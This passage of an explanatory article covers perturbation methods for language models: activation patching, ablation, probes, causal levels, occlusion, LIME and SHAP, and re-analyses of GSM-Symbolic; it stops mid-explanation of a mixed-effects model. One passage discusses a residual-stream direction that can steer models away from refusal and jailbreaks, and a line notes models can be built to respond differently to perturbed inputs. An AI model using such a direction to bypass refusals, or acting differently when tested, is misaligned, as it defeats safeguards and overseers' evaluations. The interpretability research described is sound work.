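# Perturbation experiments on language models: what they show about mechanism and reliability

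## What a perturbation experiment is and what it could show

A perturbation experiment changes a language model or its input to see what else changes. The change may be one word in a prompt or one number inside the network. Researchers run the model with and without the change, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs.

Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts them with weather, brains and economies, because a researcher who has the network can read and set every number in it exactly. Anyone patient enough could step through the arithmetic behind any answer, so in one sense nothing about the network's causes is hidden. But Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that stepping through the arithmetic doesn't answer the questions people have about a model, such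 as whether it copes with a certain kind of input or is safe to deploy. Researchers use perturbation experiments to try to get from the arithmetic to such answers, but the results usually support narrower claims than people would like to make.

### How a transformer produces the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), is modest in size, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

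Each layer contains two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the vector at the last word can take up something from a name five words earlier. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on each position separately and transform what they find there. Neither sort replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, and researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of these networks, write it as a sum, which in words is:

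residual stream after layer *n* = token vector + outputs of all attention heads up to layer *n* + outputs of all MLP layers up to layer *n*

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can experiment on a single component, for example by deleting a head's term or replacing it with another. Later components then compute on the altered total.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they are the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that a component produces while it processes a particular input.

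### What researchers can change

The prompt is the easiest thing to change, and anyone who can use a model can do it. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes of wording lowered accuracy in all seven models tested, though the drop was not statistically significant in one of them. Relative to the original prompts, accuracy fell by about 7% in GPT-5-nano and by about 36% in the small open model Gemma-2-2B. The study also took measurements inside the networks, but only for the open models, because the owners of the closed models do not give outsiders access to the internals.

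A researcher can also change the text a model is writing, for instance by turning a 12 into a 15 halfway through its written working and letting it continue. The change can affect what the model writes next because each new token is fed back into the model as input. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) used this process to replace every occurrence of one word with another in the model's own output, testing 19 models with public weights.

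To change activations, a researcher interrupts the computation partway through, for example to overwrite the output of one attention head. The researcher must be able to run a copy of the network, so in practice only the developer and people the developer gives access to can do this, unless the model's weights are public.

Changing the weights requires the same access. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) briefly trained a model on a single example to put "glam" in place of "duck" in "A duck quacks". They then checked whether the change affected only other sentences about the bird or also sentences about ducking one's head.

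### Activation patching

The most common experiment on activations is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model three times to find out which components carry the information about the landmark.

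1. In the clean run the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations of the components of interest.
2. In the corrupted run it processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output, which should now favour "Rome".
3. In the patched run it processes the Colosseum prompt again, except that at one chosen component the researcher overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run. Everything downstream computes on the altered value.

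If patching moves the output back towards "Paris", the component carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer. The researcher then repeats the third step for every head or MLP layer and maps the effects.

To put a number on the effect, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", scaled so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

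effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In a hypothetical example, the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so patching that component alone restores 60% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

What an activation patching experiment can detect depends on how its two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the activations for "The Colosseum is in" hold many facts, including that the text is English, that it concerns a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, while swapping in activations from an Italian version of the sentence traces the language. The experiment can't detect information that both prompts share. For example, comparing "Angela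 Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that deal with the person but miss any that contribute only the information that the answer should be a country.

The procedure can also run in two directions. The version above, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run, is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a hypothetical circuit. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompt consists of random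 words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Denoising the head has no effect, because "Nobel" arrives at a position that still holds a random word. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize" completely, because its saved activation already contains the result of all earlier computation. Denoising alone would therefore identify the neuron but miss the head that supplies half its input.

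The reverse happens when two components can each do the job alone. Noising either one changes nothing, because the other still works, so a researcher who only ran noising experiments would conclude that neither matters. Denoising either one restores the answer. The work on GPT-2 small found spare heads of this kind.

### Ablations and probes

Ablation is less precise than patching. It removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on some other input, in which case it amounts to noising. Because this removes everything the component carries on that input, a drop in performance may mean that the model has lost the landmark or that it has lost track of the language. Zero also has no special meaning inside a network, and later layers may never receive an all-zero output from a head in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), which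 describes a software library for such experiments, labels zero ablation off-distribution "by construction" for this reason. A model that fails after zero ablation may have lost a part it relied on, or it may be reacting to an unusual internal state. Patching from a similar prompt reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. Unlike a perturbation, it changes nothing in the model. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, and earlier work gives reason to doubt that it does. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that probes can learn to reproduce randomly assigned labels, and Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that how well a probe predicts a property is not correlated with how much the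 model's task depends on it.

### Three claims, and the evidence for each

Papers draw three kinds of conclusion from results like these. A sensitivity claim is that changing X changes the output under the tested conditions, for example, "overwriting this head lowers the score of 'Paris' on these 500 prompts". A mechanism claim is that a particular internal process produces the behaviour, for example, "this head looks up where landmarks are". A reliability claim is that the model will behave acceptably on untested inputs, for example, "the model can be trusted on the location of landmarks".

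A patching experiment establishes the sensitivity claim more or less directly. Claims about mechanism and reliability each need a separate further argument, because a correctly described mechanism may still give wrong answers on unusual inputs, and a model may do well across very broad tests even though nobody knows how it works. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that patching results hold for the prompts in the experiment and do not show how the model behaves outside them.

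Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) divides causal questions into three levels, which help to identify what is missing in a given case. Association concerns which things occur together, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what happens if somebody acts, for instance by doubling the price. Counterfactual questions concern a single past case, such as whether aspirin stopped my headache. Evidence from one level does not in general answer questions from a higher one. For example, sales records alone don't show the effect of doubling the price, because customers may respond in ways the old records don't contain. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that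 for almost all causal models, observational data don't settle the higher-level questions.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to a behaviour that matters for safety, a model's refusal of harmful requests.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, marks whether the model refused each one, and finds that the activations at some layer predict the refusals. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there. A concept in an earlier layer could influence both the activations and the refusals, with no causal link between the two.

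At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites the layer's activations and counts refusals again. If the refusal rate changes, then refusal is sensitive to intervention at that layer under the tested conditions. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or how the model will respond to jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a refusal) that nobody has tried yet. In 2024, for example, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream that can steer models towards refusal or away from it. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the only structure involved, or the whole of how a model represents refusal.

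The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse one particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. A correct answer applies only to that run. Extending it to other prompts requires what Pearl calls a structural model, which specifies the variables and how each depends on the others.

Pearl places counterfactuals beyond the reach of experiments because nobody can treat a patient and then run the same patient again untreated. With a language model, anyone who has the weights can run the same prompt again with one activation altered. If the question is about that activation, the second run seems to answer it, because the network serves as its own structural model. Joshi and colleagues are stricter. They hold that ordinary patching lacks the structural model a counterfactual needs, so they treat noising as a practical step towards showing necessity,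 not as proof of it. Their caution matters most when the question is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had registered the request as dangerous. No rerun can settle that question, because nobody knows which activations make up "registered as dangerous" and therefore which to alter.

Mismatches between claim and evidence seem common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the level of each claim's wording in Pearl's causal hierarchy with the level of the method behind it. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. This count depends on assigning verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to Pearl's levels, but some researchers use those verbs out of habit, so the count is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

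### Why intervention counts for more than correlation

The preference for intervention has a philosophical basis in the interventionist view of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. On this view, "X causes Y" means roughly that Y would change under a suitable intervention on X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading correlates with storms because air pressure affects both. If someone sets the dial by hand, at random, the correlation disappears. In the refusal example, the probed layer may be like the barometer, and the earlier concept like the air pressure. No amount of further probing would reveal this, but overwriting the layer might.

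Under Woodward's conditions, a manipulation counts as an intervention only if it alone sets X, cutting X off from its usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, or be caused by something that does, and it must leave Y's other causes unchanged. Giving patients a pill fails these conditions if the drug in it does nothing and they recover because they were given something.

Activation patching meets the first condition very well, better than most laboratory science does, because the saved value replaces whatever the network would have computed. The condition about bypasses is harder to meet, and whether a patch meets it depends on how the researcher describes X. If X is the output of a certain head, the patch meets the condition. If X is "the model's information about which city", it may not, because the head's output can also carry the country, the language or the length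 of the landmark's name. The patch changes these too, much as giving someone a pill also produces a placebo effect. The same experiment therefore supports a stronger causal claim about the head's output than about the city information.

An intervention can also produce the predicted effect in a network that has no learned mechanism behind it. One popular method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction in the activations until swapping it between inputs has the effect the researcher predicted. Rozner and Shain note that earlier tests of this method found substantial effects even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A test on such a network is a null comparison, the same analysis run where the claimed effect is known to be absent. Their own method passed one. When they measured how well the spread of damage separated the "-er" of "teacher" from the "-er" of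 "taller", RoBERTa-large scored 0.89 after training and 0.52 with random weights, where 0.5 is chance.

### Two programs that pass the same tests

Intervention can separate explanations that fit the same correlations, but only if the experiment includes an intervention for which they predict different results. Two small programs show how this can go wrong. Every value is 0 or 1, x is the input, y is the output, and h and k are two internal components.

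```
Program A:   h = x;   k = x;   y = h
Program B:   h = x;   k = x;   y = h and k
```

Program A uses only h. Program B needs both, and gives 1 only when h and k are both 1.

| Test | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1, with h set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, with k set to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, with h set to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 1, with k set to 0 | 1 | 0 |

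Suppose a researcher has run the first four tests, which include every possible input and an intervention on each component, and the programs have responded identically. The researcher can correctly report that the output is sensitive to h and that h is necessary on input 1, but cannot yet tell whether k plays any part. The last two tests settle this, one by denoising h and the other by noising k.

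On ordinary inputs, h and k always agree, so nobody would notice that program B depends on k. If an unusual input or a fault made k come out as 0 when it should be 1, program A would still give the right answer and program B would fail. Someone who had settled on A as the explanation because it matched the four tests would not expect this failure.

The remaining tests are easy to list when there are two components, but a network with 100 attention heads has more than 10³⁰ different sets of heads that a researcher could patch at the same time, not counting the choice of prompts. Researchers can instead write a proposed mechanism as a program and test its predictions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to swap internal states between pairs of inputs, in both the network and the program, and count how often the two outputs agree. Suppose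 the hypothesis is program A but the network really runs program B. Swapping h over all four pairs of inputs then gives agreement in three cases out of four. The outputs disagree when h comes from input 1 and goes into a run on input 0.

A perfect score would be much better evidence, but it may still not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested two candidate algorithms on a small network that computes exclusive-or (1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). It found 159 mappings from an algorithm to the network's activations with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

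## Removing words to explain a model's answer

Someone who wants to know why a language model classified a film review as negative can delete a word and see whether the classification changes. Feature attribution extends this idea to the whole input by scoring how much each part, or feature, contributed to the output. The features are usually words or sentences in a text and pixels in an image. Some attribution methods use the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the input. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP instead remove parts of the input. They need only the model's outputs, so they also work on models whose internals are secret.

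### Three ways to score a word

Occlusion deletes one word at a time:

importance of a word = model's score for its answer on the whole text − its score with that word left out

Deleting each word of an *n*-word text in turn takes *n* extra runs. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) used a version of this method on sentiment classifiers. Some words had negative importance, meaning that the classifier did better without them. One was "revelatory", in a review that called a film flat but praised one performance. Such cases help find errors because they show where a classifier relies on a sentiment word without accounting for its context. But deleting single words misses redundancy. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring", deleting either may change nothing, just as noising one of two redundant components changes nothing inside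 a network.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that deletes several words at once. LIME makes many copies of the text with random sets of words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with one weight per word. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The user sees the few words with the largest weights. In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that the classification of one post depended on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

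A weighted sum has no way to express that "good" means one thing alone and another after "not". SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, handles combinations by averaging over them. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the words, and the winnings are the model's score. For word *i* in a text whose *n* words form the set *N*:

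φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's score when only the words in S are present, so the second bracket is how much adding word *i* changes the score. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the words in S come before *i* when all the words are put in random order.

Suppose the review is "film not good", and v is the model's score for "positive", measured from an empty text. The scores are invented.

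| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| film | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| good | 4 |
| film, not | −1 |
| film, good | 4 |
| not, good | −3 |
| film, not, good | −3 |

With three words, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each single word and 1/3 for a pair.

φ(not) = (1/3)(−1) + (1/6)(−1) + (1/6)(−7) + (1/3)(−7) = −4

φ(good) = (1/3)(4) + (1/6)(4) + (1/6)(−2) + (1/3)(−2) = 1

φ(film) = 0

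The Shapley values add up to −3, the score of the whole review. "Good" gets +1, although deleting it would raise the score from −3 to −1, so occlusion gives it −2. Both calculations are correct. Occlusion measures what "good" adds when "not" is present, while the Shapley value averages that −2 with the +4 that "good" adds when "not" is absent. A user would be mistaken to take +1 to mean that "good" made this review look more positive.

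Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with a uniqueness proof. Among methods that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three. In the example, a weighted sum fitted equally to all eight rows predicts −1.5 for the full review, but the model's output is −3.

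The proof takes the table of scores as given, but computing those scores requires choosing what to feed the model in place of a missing word. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which uses Shapley values to divide the credit for an answer between the words of a question and the parts of an image, calls the procedure that supplies the replacement an imputer. Lundberg and Lee average over values that the missing features could take, and often simplify by assuming that features are independent, although the words of a sentence depend on each other.

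### The damage and the word

Some rows of the table are texts that hardly anyone would write. If the fragments "not" and "film not" scored −5 instead of −1 and no other row changed, the Shapley value of "not" would become −6 and that of "good" would triple to 3, even though the model would score every intelligible review as before.

The central difficulty with removing words is that a text with gaps is unlike the text the model was trained on (off-distribution), so the model's response may reflect the damage to the text rather than the absence of that particular word. Zeroing an activation inside the network causes the same problem.

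In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed that models can behave strangely on texts with words removed. They kept deleting the least important word as long as the model's answer stayed the same, which should leave only the words that matter. They call this procedure input reduction. In reading comprehension, it shortened the questions to 2.3 words on average. One model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla, with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

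People could not reliably answer from the reduced versions. On 200 reading questions that the model had answered correctly, their scores fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, with credit for partly correct answers. On questions about images, their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%.

Feng and colleagues blame the models more than the attribution scores, because training had not taught the models to lose confidence on nonsense. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" had the lowest importance of any word, and the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9 without it. The low score therefore accurately reflected what the model responded to, even if it looks absurd to a person. The rankings were also unstable. In another question, deleting one other word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important. These small models predate large language models, so the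 figures don't apply to current systems, but they show why an importance ranking can't be read as a list of the words needed to answer the question.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of a model's failure on damaged photographs comes from not having seen such damage in training. They replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with an average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 77% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, accuracy reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information had survived the damage, but the first network couldn't use it.

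Hooker and colleagues built a test called remove and retrain. It deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network, and checks how far accuracy falls. Three common gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking, though two variants that combined many noisy estimates did much better. The study did not cover text, occlusion, LIME or SHAP. The new network may also learn to use clues that the original ignored, so accuracy can hold up even if the ranking correctly found everything the original relied on. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different model and that redundant features can make a good ranking look bad. Their method is better evidence about where a dataset holds information than about why a particular model gave a particular answer.

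A good objection to worrying about damaged inputs is that if a researcher replaces a word and a particular trained model's output changes, the replacement certainly caused the change. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept this point but argue that the problem lies in how people interpret the scores, which they expect to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and a researcher then explains its outputs by replacing each word with a special mask token. The training data contained no mask tokens, so the output for one depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. Every importance score subtracts that output, so two classifiers that agree on every real word could give the same word different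 importance. The scores still measure each classifier's sensitivity to the replacement, but that sensitivity depends partly on how the classifier handles the mask token.

### Gentler removals and better comparisons

One reply is to remove words in a way that disturbs the model less. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, by removing random words and measuring how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced the words with mask tokens or hid them from the attention heads. Averaging the model's predictions over natural replacements from another language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Fluent replacements may add new evidence, as when "good" becomes "bad".

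Replacing words with synonyms avoids that danger but keeps the meaning that the researcher wants to remove. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, found that masking drastically affected five small language models, while synonyms and typing errors had little effect. They could find usable synonyms for only 16% to 18% of the words in their two sentiment datasets.

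Training on damaged texts works better. Hase and colleagues added copies of the training texts with most words hidden, keeping the original labels. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points and raised it on damaged ones by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words. Feng and colleagues instead trained their models to be uncertain about reduced questions. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall, and the Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did". Even so, people scored only 52 on the new reduced questions.

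*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effect of removing parts of the input and if the model was trained on inputs with parts removed in the same way. This standard is sensible for a new model, but it doesn't help explain an answer from a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model.

If researchers don't retrain the model, they can at least compare an explanation's scores with chance and try more than one kind of removal. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did both in *ICE*, using seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of words that an attribution method ranked highest, removed the rest, and checked how often this preserved the model's answer better than 50 random selections of the same size. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the top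 words for Llama 3.2 beat random selections 86% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance, when they were replaced with words from other texts. For Qwen 2.5, both kinds of removal gave about 77%, which is much better evidence that the ranking had found words the model used.

Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method scored below 50%, meaning they did worse than random words, though a few were only just below. Basu and Chakraborty tested scores based on attention and gradients, so their results don't show how LIME and SHAP rank. But tests of LIME and SHAP often rely on the same deletions. Since the way words are removed can change the result by 44 points, those tests should also use a second removal method.

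### Attribution for large language models

A sentiment classifier outputs one label, while a chatbot writes a passage, often a different one each time. The Shapley guarantees assume that the same input always gives the same output. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, show that whether those guarantees hold under random sampling depends on how a researcher implements the method. The theoretical basis is even weaker for open-ended writing, where *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports no known well-founded theory of Shapley values.

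Removing text that a user thinks is essential can also have little effect on a large model's output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the sentences an attribution method had selected did only limited harm to the output, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. A low score may therefore mean that a sentence was irrelevant, or that the model had already learned the same information in training. High scores are ambiguous too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural text can trigger unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal. If deleting a word makes a chatbot refuse, the probability of its original answer falls sharply, and the word looks vital. A developer can also build a model to respond differently to perturbed inputs than to ordinary ones.

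Researchers still use removal to judge new explanation methods. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces the sentences of a prompt one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, with the token that normally marks the end of a text. The faster the probability of the original output falls, the better the ranking. The paper's own method won all 40 comparisons in one set of tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3. This is good evidence that the method finds sentences whose replacement lowers that probability, but a prompt full of end-of-text tokens is an odd input.

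Checking that the scores add up to the model's output is not enough to validate an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods built to satisfy this property pass the check trivially. *Shapley in Context* (2026) offers a more substantial defence of Shapley values for language models, finding that on financial text they respect rules drawn from financial expertise. That makes them easier for a risk manager to use, but it doesn't show whether the model was responding to the loss of a word or to the gap left in the text.

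### What no attribution score can guarantee

Natural inputs would not solve everything. People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed, for instance whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods can fail completely at this. The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear:

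- Complete means that the scores add up to the output on this input minus the average output over a baseline, which is a chosen set of reference inputs.
- Linear means that if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline values.

SHAP has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input.

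The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the example and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it, which is usually true of neural networks of reasonable size. Under these assumptions, suppose a rule uses only the attribution score to decide between any two ways the model might behave near the example, such as its output rising or falling with income. The rule's guaranteed rates of correct verdicts on the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

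Suppose a model's only feature is income, and it scores an applicant at 0.6 and averages 0.4 over the baseline. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference, 0.2, regardless of how the score changes with income near this applicant. The score could rise with income there in one model and fall in another, and both would give income the same attribution as long as their scores further away keep the average at 0.4.

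This is a worst-case result, so the methods might do better on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images. None of the data was text. The theorem doesn't directly cover deleting a word either, because a word is either present or absent and the proof needs features with more than a few possible values. Still, the +1 for "good" in "film not good" shows that a similar misreading is possible.

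Their remedy is to choose the question first and test it directly on the model. For ten continuous features and a model whose output can't change too steeply, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Questions about words can take far fewer runs. To see what happens to a classifier's verdict without "good", a user can delete the word and run the classifier once more.

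### What a score establishes about one answer

An occlusion score measures how much the model's score for an answer changed when the researcher removed a particular word from one text in a particular way. If the model runs without random sampling, anyone with access to it can check the result. A Shapley value averages many such changes, mostly measured on texts the user never submitted, so it has no definite meaning unless the removal method and baseline are stated with it.

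Neither score identifies a mechanism. A classifier might give "film not good" a low score because it can process negation in general, or because it has learned to treat the pair "not good" as negative. Either mechanism could produce the same eight rows of the table. Testing reviews such as "film never good" and "film not at all good" could separate the two explanations, with the advantage that people write such phrases.

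The scores are more useful for finding evidence that a model is unreliable than for showing that it is reliable. Once LIME had highlighted "Posting", the newsgroup classifier's 94% accuracy was no longer a reason to trust it on posts from elsewhere. If LIME had highlighted "God" and "church" instead, there would have been one less reason to doubt the classifier on that post, but the classifier could still have depended on "Posting" in the next.

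## Changing the names and numbers in mathematics problems

Rewriting a whole question produces another ordinary question, without the gaps that deleting words would leave. In mathematics, researchers can also calculate the new correct answer and check the model's answer against it. If a model solves a problem about 62 toys but fails the same problem about 238 toys, it may have produced the first answer by imitating similar problems from its training data rather than by working it out.

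Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) drew roughly this conclusion from tests of 25 models in *GSM-Symbolic*, which reached a very wide audience. Other researchers have since rechecked the paper's statistics, choice of numbers and question wording, and most of the evidence has turned out weaker than it looked.

### New versions of old problems

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It is so widely used that some of its test questions may have ended up in the models' training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these test questions into templates, replacing the names and numbers with variables and setting conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 new tests of 100 questions each. Every prompt began with eight solved examples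 and asked the model to think step by step.

They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that change the calculation, and a further set by adding a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
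| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Scores also varied across the 50 tests, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b, although all 50 require the same reasoning.

Adding irrelevant clauses reduced accuracy the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Several models still did poorly when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, though some weaker models improved a lot.

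Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models cannot reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". Their experiment measured the models' sensitivity to changes in the problems, so to support this claim about mechanism they had to rule out chance, harder arithmetic and unclear questions as explanations.

### How much of a drop could be chance

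Suppose a model would solve 90% of all problems of a certain kind. On any particular 100 of them it may score a little more or less, because some sets happen to suit it better. The typical size of this error is called the standard error:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of problems) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

The score will typically be off by about 3 points, and about 95% of the time it will fall between 84 and 96. Using 400 problems would halve the error. Generating 5,000 new versions helps much less, because the score on the originals still comes from 100 answers. For example, Gemma2-27b's drop from 92.0 to 88.3 is not much larger than the 2.7-point standard error of the first score.

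In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov applied standard statistical tests to the published scores. When they tested each model separately, only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. When they pooled sets of seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of a general drop. But every model did significantly worse on the problems with irrelevant clauses.

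They also explained why scores vary more on harder tests, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken as a sign that pattern matching was becoming more difficult. The standard error on 100 problems is 3 points at 90% accuracy and 5 points at 50%. Any change that lowers a high score towards 50% will therefore increase the variation, whatever mechanism the model uses.

In a reply added to their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that has understood a problem should solve it every time the names change, so chance should hardly affect the results. Gemma2-9b does not do this, which is good evidence that it is inconsistent, but a model can be inconsistent without doing worse on average. Inconsistency also doesn't show that the model is imitating its training data, because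 a solver who reasons correctly but makes occasional slips is inconsistent too.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 25 models on the original problems and the versions with new names and numbers. They left out the four OpenAI models and one from Microsoft, and they did not study the irrelevant clauses.

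Fifty versions of one problem tend to be easy or hard together, so 5,000 answers contain much less information than 5,000 unrelated ones would. To allow for this, Długosz and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that gives each template its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × variant + u(template)

Here *variant* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a rewritten one, *u* measures how easy the template is, and *b* is the effect of rewriting. The effect is easier to interpret as an odds ratio, e to the power *b*. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.5 would cut them to 2 to 1, which is a success rate of 67%.

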